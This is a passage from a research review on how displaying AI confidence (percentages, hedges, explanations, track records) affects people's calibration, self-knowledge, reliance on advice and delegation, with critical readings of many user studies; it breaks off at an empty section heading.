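| Feedback on 20 extra cases | Lower | Higher | Takes extra time and needs cases with known answers |

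Considering the opposite and getting feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. The researchers suspect the stakes were too low, which is plausible, since losing a 10-coin bet cost 5 cents.

Calibration may have improved because people got better at the task rather than at judging their own ability. Most people in these income tasks are overconfident, and an overconfident person can reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy just by getting more answers right. Accuracy rose in all three groups. The group with feedback had also practised on 20 additional cases with the answers supplied, which may have taught them about incomes. Researchers could check this by giving the control group the same 20 cases and answers without any comment on their confidence.

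People's impressions were a poor guide to which methods worked. The control group had the worst calibration, but they rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than people who considered the opposite or got feedback did. Good methods may therefore seem unhelpful to the people who use them, because they raise doubts those people would not otherwise have had.

Cau and Spano tested the same kind of feedback again and got a less encouraging result. Their 159 participants judged 20 incomes, with feedback on every answer, and then saw a summary that labelled them overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. When they judged another 20 incomes, a third of the participants worked alone, a third answered and could then revise after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence, and a third got help that varied with their earlier results.

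Among the 53 people who worked alone, the expected calibration error was 0.19, or 19 percentage points, during the feedback and afterwards. The researchers classed 42 of them as overconfident in the first part and 44 in the second, so twenty corrections and an explicit label had not made them more cautious.

This does not quite contradict Ma and colleagues, who compared people who had received feedback with people who had not. Cau and Spano gave everyone feedback and measured the starting level while giving it. If participants adjusted after the first few corrections, the starting level of 0.19 would already include some of the benefit. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a short course of feedback reliably corrects overconfidence.

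The people who could revise their answers seemed to do much better, with a calibration error of 0.09, compared with 0.19 for those who worked alone. Cau and Spano's statistical test puts the difference at 0.08, somewhat less than the averages imply. This evidence for confidence displays seems weaker when first and final answers are measured separately. People's error was 0.16 before they saw the AI's prediction for a case and fell to 0.09 only after they had seen it.

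About three-quarters of the improvement came from the final answers, which people gave while they could see the AI's answer and confidence. Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing with the AI and adopting its confidence. Overconfident people in this group gave the same final answer as the AI 88% of the time, and when the AI was wrong, their final answer was also wrong 86% of the time. Someone who copies both the answer and the percentage from a well-calibrated system will be well calibrated too, even if they are no better at judging their own ability.

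The smaller fall in first answers, from 0.19 to 0.16, is more relevant to self-knowledge. It could be a real benefit of working with the AI, but the researchers do not report a test of it. The experiment compared working with the AI to working without it, so the AI's predictions alone could have produced the change, even if showing its confidence had no effect.

Seeing the AI's confidence may not help people judge their own ability as much as knowing their ability helps them use the AI's confidence. In their third experiment, Ma and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to all 117 participants and gave about half of them the feedback session beforehand. Those who had the session were better calibrated in their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. This rule is sensible only if a person's own confidence reflects their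 accuracy. It misled them when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, and in those cases they made more errors than people who had not had the session.

Their first answers were right 78% of the time, already above the AI's 75%. This again suggests that people learned about the task as well as their own ability from the session, and that some of the benefit came from better first answers.

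### Changing confidence without improving self-knowledge

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting people's self-confidence directly. They would raise it when a person is about to follow bad advice and lower it when the person is about to reject good advice. They distinguish this from calibration because the aim is a particular level of confidence, whether or not it matches the person's accuracy.

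In one study, 121 participants made 2,420 predictions about whether a company's share price would rise or fall, based on a short summary of what its managers had told analysts. After each prediction, participants saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80% and could change their own. When the two disagreed, people who had been less sure of their own answer accepted the AI's more often.

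| | Accepted when less self-confident | Accepted when more self-confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| AI was wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that perfect control over self-confidence could improve the performance of person and AI by 47.6% in the first situation and 51.6% in the second. These figures are relative changes in how often people accepted the advice, which rose from 27.9% to 41.2% in the first situation and fell from 43.2% to 20.9% in the second. They don't measure gains in accuracy, which would also depend on how often people and AI disagreed and how often each was right.

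The researchers compared decisions that people happened to be more or less sure of, without raising or lowering anyone's confidence to see whether that changed how much advice they accepted. Difficult summaries may have made people both less sure and more willing to accept help. If so, changing people's confidence would have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

Even a system with perfect control over a person's confidence could not choose whether to raise or lower it without information on whether the AI was right. With that information, the system could correct the AI's answer instead. In practice it would have to work from averages, for example by raising the confidence of experts in markets where they usually beat the AI.

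Takayanagi and colleagues wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative version of each summary, all with the same facts, and randomly chose which one each participant saw. People were more confident after reading the positive and negative versions than the neutral one. The researchers suggest rewriting summaries like this to make experts surer of themselves. But readers would feel more certain because of the tone, and would probably take that feeling as a sign that they understood the company better. This is a concern for anyone hoping to improve self-knowledge, because wording can easily shift self-confidence even when the evidence stays the same.

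### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of their answers are wrong. Li and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Cau and Spano all measured calibration error, but none reports metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Ma and colleagues' comparison of conditions with and without the AI's confidence therefore leaves open whether the display improved this ability.

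In Li and colleagues' study, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident before they worked with the AI, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 during the work and 0.03 afterwards, neither of which differed significantly from zero. If everyone's confidence moves towards the same level, it becomes a weaker guide to who is good at the task. But the researchers did not test whether the correlations differed from each other, and falls of this size could be due to chance. The correlations also compare people with one another, so they do not show whether a given person was more confident when right than when wrong.

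Ma and colleagues collected ratings that could answer this question, because every participant rated their own 20 first answers before seeing the AI's. Twenty answers is a small number for estimating each person's sensitivity, but a comparison between groups might still detect a large effect.

A test of this kind must use answers that people give without seeing the AI's advice, because copying can produce a good sensitivity score as well as good calibration. Take the 20 cases that Ma and colleagues used and imagine a participant who always copies the AI. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the AI shows exactly 60% on ten cases and gets six right, and shows exactly 90% on the other ten and gets nine right. The participant ends up with 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which make 75 pairs. In 36 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence, and another 33 are ties. With ties counting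 as half, the score is

(36 + 16.5) ÷ 75 = 0.70.

That is better than the 0.62 that Fernandes and colleagues found for people working with ChatGPT, even though this participant has not judged their own answers.

A convincing experiment would give everyone the same AI predictions and measure sensitivity on unaided answers before and after they work with the AI. Half the participants would also see the AI's confidence, and half of each group would learn the right answer after every case. If people learn about their own ability by comparing their confidence with the AI's, those who see the AI's confidence should improve more than those who see only its predictions. If they improve only when they also learn the right answers, the comparison needs feedback to work. If people with feedback improve equally with and without the AI's confidence, they are learning from their own mistakes rather than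 from the AI's confidence.

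## Do the accuracy and the form of the display matter?

In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, the AI's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that users of real systems can't rely on such a match. Some researchers have therefore deliberately shown people confidence that was too high or too low. Others have varied the form of the display, comparing percentages with explanations, track records and phrases such as "I'm not sure".

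Nearly all of these researchers measured accuracy, trust and reliance (how far people follow the AI's advice). No one measured the sense of control in the main experiments. Several researchers asked people how sure they were of their own answers, but few compared those ratings with accuracy, so there is only a little evidence on how well people know their own ability.

### Confidence that is too high or too low

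In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had written the advice and made it right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice's accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was misleading, and on five it was medium.

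Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers on the eight puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on the seven with misleading ones. Misleading labels caused two kinds of error. Participants who started with the right answer gave it up more often when the AI's wrong answer carried high confidence, and those who started with a wrong answer tended to keep it when the AI's right answer carried low confidence. The second problem was more severe, because those participants kept their wrong answer more often than they switched, while fewer than half of those who started with the right answer changed it even when the AI was confidently wrong.

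Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but each participant saw both kinds of label from the same system. Since eight labels pointed the right way and seven the wrong way, high or low confidence said almost nothing about whether an answer was right. Across those fifteen puzzles, the average gain was

(8 × 20 + 7 × 2) ÷ 15 = 11.6 points.

The experiment shows that people follow the label, whether doing so helps or hurts them. It doesn't show that a well-calibrated system would raise accuracy by 20 points, because nobody saw the advice without a label and some of the gain probably came from the advice alone. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard. Participants rated their self-confidence before and after the advice, but the researchers used these ratings in an index of reliance and did not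 test self-knowledge.

People might be able to protect themselves if they noticed that a system's confidence was wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and Lee (2024) tested this with 252 people, who had to say whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The researchers told half the participants whether the AI's confidence was too low, accurate or too high, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos.

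| | AI shows 60% on average | AI shows 70% on average | AI shows 80% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without help** | | | |
| Judged the AI's confidence correctly | 29% | 76% | 26% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| **With help** | | | |
| Judged the AI's confidence correctly | 76% | 71% | 74% |
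| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, about two-thirds of the people who used an underconfident or overconfident AI thought its confidence was appropriate. They followed the overconfident AI too often and the underconfident one too rarely. With help, most people recognised the problem, but their accuracy barely improved. Those who knew the AI was overconfident now followed it too rarely instead of too often.

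The three AIs gave equally useful information, because someone who knows that an AI is overconfident by 10 points can subtract 10 from every number. Instead of making this correction, participants reported less trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as before. The mismatch was also fairly small compared with the one on the geometry conjectures mentioned earlier, where a model's average confidence exceeded its success rate by about 52 points. This experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an error that large.

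Both experiments showed everyone some form of confidence. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared advice with and without it. In the study, 135 people sorted 192 blurred images into 16 categories, with advice from a classifier that was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer. Others saw all 16 categories in shades of green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

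Showing confidence raised the odds of a right final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without the display would be right about 73% of the time with it when using the best classifier, and about 64% when using the worst. The display also made people more likely to change their answers after seeing the worst classifier's advice, and less likely to change them after seeing the best classifier's advice.

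The researchers suspect that the display did harm because the worst classifier was also the worst calibrated. The 2023 French experiment fits this explanation, because its worst system's confidence matched its reliability and showing that confidence did not significantly reduce accuracy. But the evidence from the image task is weaker than its small p-values suggest. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis, as the researchers describe it, accounts for how blurred an image was but not for differences in skill between people.

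### Why calibration is not enough

An AI that shows 70% on every case and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in choosing when to follow it. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone can do no better than always accept its answer, and will be right 70% of the time. Now take another AI that is also right 70% of the time but shows 95% on half the cases and 45% on the other half, both accurately. If the person is equally good at both halves, they can follow the AI on the first half and trust themselves on the second. They will then be right in

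(95 + 60) ÷ 2 = 77.5% of cases.

The second AI is no better calibrated than the first, but it has higher metacognitive sensitivity. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much this should help a person who makes the best possible use of the AI's confidence. In the simplest version of their model, the person has the same chance c of being right on every case, and the AI is right with probability θ. The person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than c. Their expected accuracy is then

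c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = (logit c − logit θ) ÷ d − d ÷ 2.

d is the gap, in standard deviations, between the AI's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. Logit p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person ignores a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(r + d) of its wrong answers. The first part of the formula therefore covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they correctly follow the AI.

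For example, take a person who is right 55% of the time and an AI that is right 66% of the time with a nearly perfect sensitivity score of 0.99. The person should ignore about 4% of the AI's right answers and 93% of its wrong ones, which gives

0.55 × (0.66 × 0.04 + 0.34 × 0.93) + 0.66 × 0.96 = 0.82.

They would be right 82% of the time, well above what either could achieve alone.

Li and Steyvers then ran an experiment in which 110 people watched clouds of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then revise their own answer. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a person who is right 55% of the time alone, the average across the experiment.

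| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity score | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people did better the more sensitive its confidence was. The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time but helped people more than the 66% AIs with sensitivity scores of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, so a buyer who compared these systems on accuracy alone would have chosen a less helpful one.

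Participants saw the right answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn what the AI's numbers meant. People who seldom find out whether an AI was right may benefit much less. Participants also rated their own confidence before and after the advice, but the reported results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether a more sensitive AI helped people judge their own ability.

Sensitivity is also harder to fix than calibration. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the numbers. For the AIs in the city photo task, they could have added or subtracted 10 points. Li and Steyvers note that improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training. Rescaling can't help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

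### A percentage or an explanation?

People can check an explanation, whereas a percentage shows only how far to trust an answer, not why. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They randomly assigned 100 students to work alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Each student worked on ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong on four.

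Students who saw the AI's probability for every option rejected its wrong answer and found the right one in 30 of 80 cases (37.5%). Those who read an explanation written by a language model did so in 13 of 80 (16.2%). Each group had 20 students, who each faced four errors. A test across all four kinds of support fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .055). The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI models, and one model's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's.

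The explanations partly made up for this because students who read them followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 75.8% for those who saw probabilities. Overall accuracy was about 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, and did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. All four groups did far better than students working alone, who were right 24.6% of the time.

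On questions from the American law school admission test, explanations did better than probabilities. The study had 80 students and again used an AI that was wrong on four questions out of ten.

| | AI's answer only | With probabilities | With an expert's explanation | With the AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's right answers | 62.5% | 55.0% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| Caught the AI's errors | 27.5% | 35.0% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
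| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 47.0% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

The advantage in overall accuracy is clear, but the advantage in catching errors is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying mistake.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal argument because readers can check each step against the question, while for a visual puzzle they have to translate the explanation into shapes. They also note that the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers on the law school questions. The percentages shown to those students therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the result is weaker evidence about percentages in general than about uninformative ones.

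Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring self-knowledge. Twenty-seven students answered visual puzzles alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

| | Accuracy | Average self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

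The AI's answer made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. They may have become more confident because they felt they understood the answer, or because they had looked at the same puzzle a third time. It is unclear which, because no student got a third look without an explanation.

A larger experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did not find that explanations raise self-confidence. People's average confidence in their decisions was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 whether the AI explained its uncertainty, explained its verdict or explained nothing. They were about 0.25 points more confident when the AI was highly certain than when it was not, and about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. Their confidence seems to have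 followed the AI's certainty somewhat more closely than the accuracy of its advice.

### The system's record on similar cases

A display can also show the AI's track record, such as "right on 62% of similar cases". In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this with an ordinary confidence score. They asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases, and participants got feedback after every decision.

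To produce the track record, the researchers trained a second model to find where the first tended to go wrong. This second model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the display showed how often the AI had been right about the relevant group.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
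| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. Showing the overall accuracy added little because, like the AI that always shows 70%, it gave people no way to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The researchers did not report a test of whether showing confidence or the track record improved accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone. They also recruited the group without an AI separately, so chance differences between the batches may have affected the comparison.

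Of the AI's eight errors, four came with a suitably low number and four with a misleadingly high one. People who saw the number, as either a confidence score or a track record, were less likely to follow an error when the number was low and more likely to follow it when the number was high, compared with people who saw only the AI's answer. The track record seemed to mislead people slightly less than the confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

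*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to recommend designs for doctors. Its abstract attributes the benefit to the track record on similar cases and calls it especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support preferring the track record to a confidence score, which produced slightly higher accuracy. When the AI was wrong and the number shown was high, people who saw the track record were also more likely to follow the error than people who saw no number. The participants were members of the public predicting incomes, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply to doctors.

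Participants in this experiment answered a questionnaire about how well they understood the AI and how much they trusted it, and their answers did not differ between groups. The questionnaire had no questions about their own ability or their control over the decision.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of doing this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

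| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Right answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Willingness to rely on the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.34 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that first-person wording works better is weaker than the separate results suggest. They did differ in their effect on people's willingness to rely on the system, which was lowest with first-person hedges.

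People's explanations of the hedges may help account for this. With first-person hedges ("I'm not sure"), 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% with impersonal ones ("it's not clear"). People who saw impersonal hedges were more likely to think that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting information.

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so they said nothing about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more cautious in general, which was useful because the AI was wrong half the time. A separate, exploratory analysis shows the cost of this caution. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, random hedging helps only when

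8.4 × w > 3.0 × (1 − w),

which means when the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 43%. These thresholds are rough, since they rest on imprecise estimates from eight questions. Still, they suggest that a system that is right 90% of the time would do harm by hedging at random, and would need to place its hedges where it is likely to be wrong.

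This experiment also offers some evidence on self-knowledge. People who saw the AI's unhedged answers were right about 10 percentage points less often than people without an AI, but were just as confident in their final answers. When the AI hedged, people's confidence in their final answers was about 0.17 points lower out of 5. Because the hedges were random, this drop could not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, except by luck.

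Language models have often hedged in the wrong places, though not at random. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concluded that models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" do not reliably reflect a model's internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites findings that models hedge little because they favour being helpful and decisive. It also describes a 2023 study in which models stated 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants hedges to help people has to check where they appear as well as how they are worded.

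### Labels, percentages and sources in chatbots

The largest comparison of these formats suggests that the choice of format has only a small effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage of 85% or 30%, a more prominent speech bubble, icons for its sources, sources with confident or cautious wording, or nothing extra. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

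Confidence and sources each had small effects on the first ratings, and these effects disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. That is reasonable, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. But each person saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust a chatbot more if it repeatedly gave accurate warnings. Participants also judged someone else's conversation and made no decision of their own, so the experiment didn't measure reliance or sense of control.

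Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest a more basic problem, which is that people interpret a confidence percentage in different ways. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview. Someone who reads "85%" as "85% of this text is true" will look for a mistake in one part of the answer, when the whole answer may be wrong.

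Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Several used the AI's confidence to plan their own checking, which one described as deciding "how much research I should put in myself". To use a display in this way, people also need to know how good they are at checking. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could judge whether a chatbot's answers were accurate, but the survey did not test whether they were right.

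## Does a confidence display change who decides?

A confidence display can change who decides in practice, even when everyone's formal authority stays the same, because people who use the percentage to decide how much to check are also deciding how much to leave to the AI. The confidence score can also have a more direct effect if a designer programs the system to act alone when the score is high, or to stop and ask when it is low.

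### Who decides, when, and in how much detail

Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers on people and AI systems doing creative work together. They describe how decision-making authority is divided between person and AI, which they call the distribution of agency, along three dimensions. Locus is whether the person, the AI or both hold the main authority. Dynamics is whether designers fix that authority in advance or it shifts as the work goes on. Granularity is the level of detail at which each side exercises authority, from the overall goal down to a single word.

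The review builds on *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024), which uses "agency" to mean who controls how the work proceeds and who is responsible for the decisions. Zhang and colleagues added granularity as a dimension, which matters because the answer to "who decides?" can differ between levels. For example, if someone tells an AI assistant to turn down an invitation by email and sends the draft unread, the person decided to decline, but the AI decided what the email says, including the excuse.

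In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied how eight members of a chess club switched between two levels of authority while each played with an AI partner. On every turn, the player either chose the kind of piece and let the AI move it, or let the AI choose the kind of piece and made the move themselves. In the 381 choices that the researchers analysed, players chose the piece 189 times and the move 192 times. An average would show this nearly even split but not the 133 times that players switched roles.

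The players were also poor at predicting how much authority they would take. Before the game, they said which role they would prefer with weaker, equal and stronger partners, but only three of the eight played as they had said. With so few players this is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers who want to know who decides should record decisions rather than ask about preferences.

Holter, Moruzzi and El-Assady (2025) list the distribution of agency and its attribution as separate perspectives on working with AI. Distribution concerns who makes the decisions, and attribution concerns whom people credit or blame for them. People may credit or blame someone who didn't make the decisions, as when a manager signs a report that an assistant wrote.

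### Handing over work and taking it back

Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn (2016), in *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information*, tested whether a confidence display makes people hand over more work. Sixty people had half an hour to complete up to 30 tasks, choosing freely between correcting the grammar of a short English paragraph and handling a document that a software agent had transcribed from handwriting. They could check the agent's transcription, accept it without looking at it, or ignore it. The handwriting was in Filipino, which none of them knew, so checking meant comparing the two versions letter by letter.

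Half the participants saw the agent's confidence in each transcription, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The researchers simulated the agent and planted its errors. Participants received either a flat fee, more money for the agent's documents, or more money for the grammar tasks. The table shows how many of the agent's documents each group of ten completed, whether by checking them or accepting them unread.

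| | Confidence hidden | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 50 | 94 |
| Agent's documents paid more | 184 | 194 |
| Grammar tasks paid more | 28 | 66 |

People who saw the agent's confidence spent a significantly larger share of their tasks on its documents and accepted a larger share unread. The display seems to have mattered least when the agent's documents paid best, although the researchers found no significant interaction between display and payment.

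The display also changed people's reasons for accepting documents unread. Thirteen of the 30 people who saw it accepted documents unread because they felt they could rely on the agent when its confidence was high. Without the display, eight people did so, and they described gambling, running out of time or being bored.

People lost little accuracy by handing over these decisions. Across the experiment, 99 of the 126 documents that people accepted unread were correct (79%), compared with 404 of the 495 they checked (82%). The comparison is biased in favor of accepting documents unread, since people who saw the agent's confidence mostly chose its safer documents to accept this way. The display did not raise the share of tasks that people got right, so its main effect was on whether people or the agent did the work.

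A display can also prompt people to take back control. Verame and colleagues describe an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which people supervised a moving robot and could switch between letting it drive itself and steering it themselves. Those who saw the robot's confidence switched more often. They took over the steering when its confidence fell, even though its reliability had not changed.

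### The same share of decisions, but different ones

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found that showing a system's confidence made no significant overall difference to students' accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The 131 students picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with a system recommending one and being right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

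The reported averages imply that students followed about 74% of the recommendations with the labels and 73% without them, so the labels hardly changed the system's share of the decisions. With the labels, students followed about 86% of the highly confident recommendations and 63% of the others, but much of that gap arose because the highly confident recommendations were better. Students without labels would have followed about 82% and 64%, respectively, if they treated all missions alike. The labels therefore seem to have raised agreement by about 4 percentage points when confidence was high and lowered it by about 1 point otherwise.

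This small shift had a downside. Students with the labels rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations when the system was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. In an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, a common strategy among pilots was to reject every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

Explaining the recommendation gave the system more influence over students' decisions than stating its confidence did. In half the missions, students saw how the system had scored each vehicle. They then accepted 91% of its correct recommendations, up from about 86%, but caught no more of its errors. As a result, they made better decisions and agreed with the system more often.

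*Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) found that a confidence display had no measurable effect on how much people used an AI's suggestions. The researchers planned for 500 participants and analysed data from 392, of whom 307 worked with an AI. Participants spent up to ten minutes searching a map of social media posts for signs of an epidemic in an invented city. After each post they tagged, the AI suggested ten more. Depending on the group, the suggestions came with a confidence percentage, the word that had most influenced the AI, both or neither.

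The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's suggestions or how much they trusted them. The difficulty of the search mattered more. People acted on 50% of the batches of suggestions when about 36% of the posts were relevant, and on 57% when only about 9% were. The AI had more influence in the harder search, even though its suggestions were less accurate there.

Showing confidence increased delegation in the transcription experiment but not here, perhaps because the transcriptions were harder to check. Anyone who hovered over a suggested post could read it in a few seconds and see whether it mentioned an illness, so they had little need to know the AI's confidence. Checking a page of handwriting in an unknown language took most of a minute. If this explanation is right, confidence displays will shift the most authority when the AI's work is hard to check, which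 is also when people are least likely to notice that a display is wrong. Researchers could test this by varying the difficulty of checking within a single task.

### One number, two effects on delegation

Whether people delegate depends on what they think of their own ability as well as the AI's. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, and then saw the right answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each round, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

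People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. In the model that included both ratings, a belief in the AI that was 10 points higher went with 21% higher odds of delegating, and self-confidence that was 10 points higher went with 14% lower odds. These figures come from the reported coefficients of 1.92 and −1.54, which apply to the full width of each scale:

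e^(1.92 × 0.1) = 1.21 and e^(−1.54 × 0.1) = 0.86.

Participants in this experiment never saw the AI's confidence. If seeing it would have changed both ratings, the result suggests that showing high confidence should have two opposing effects, a prediction none of these studies has tested. It should make people think better of the AI, which favours delegating. Through confidence alignment, it should also raise the self-confidence of anyone less confident than the AI, which favours keeping the decision.

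The coefficients give a rough idea of the effect sizes. Suppose someone is equally likely to delegate or not, and a display raises their belief in the AI's accuracy by 10 points.

| Change in self-confidence | Chance of delegating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rises by 10 points | 51% |
| Rises by 2 points | 54% |
| Does not change | 55% |
| Falls by 10 points | 59% |

The drift that Li and colleagues measured was probably about 2 points on average, which would hardly weaken the display's effect. A drift as large as the change in belief would nearly cancel the effect. If someone starts out more confident than the AI, their self-confidence should fall while their opinion of the AI rises, and both changes should make them delegate more. The same display should therefore increase delegation most among the people who were surest of themselves.

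There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Biswas and colleagues did not raise or lower anyone's self-confidence, so something else, such as skill at the task, may explain part of the link between self-confidence and delegation. Also, participants rated their ability at a task in one experiment and a particular answer in the other. In the test suggested earlier for confidence alignment, groups see different levels of AI confidence. That test could check the prediction if it also recorded people's opinion of the AI and how often they delegate.

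A display might also influence decisions on tasks where it never appears. People in the same experiment carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, even though its accuracy changed completely. When their opinion was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who sees a chatbot display justified confidence about pictures may therefore delegate more grammar checking to it than they should.

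### Rules that act on the AI's confidence

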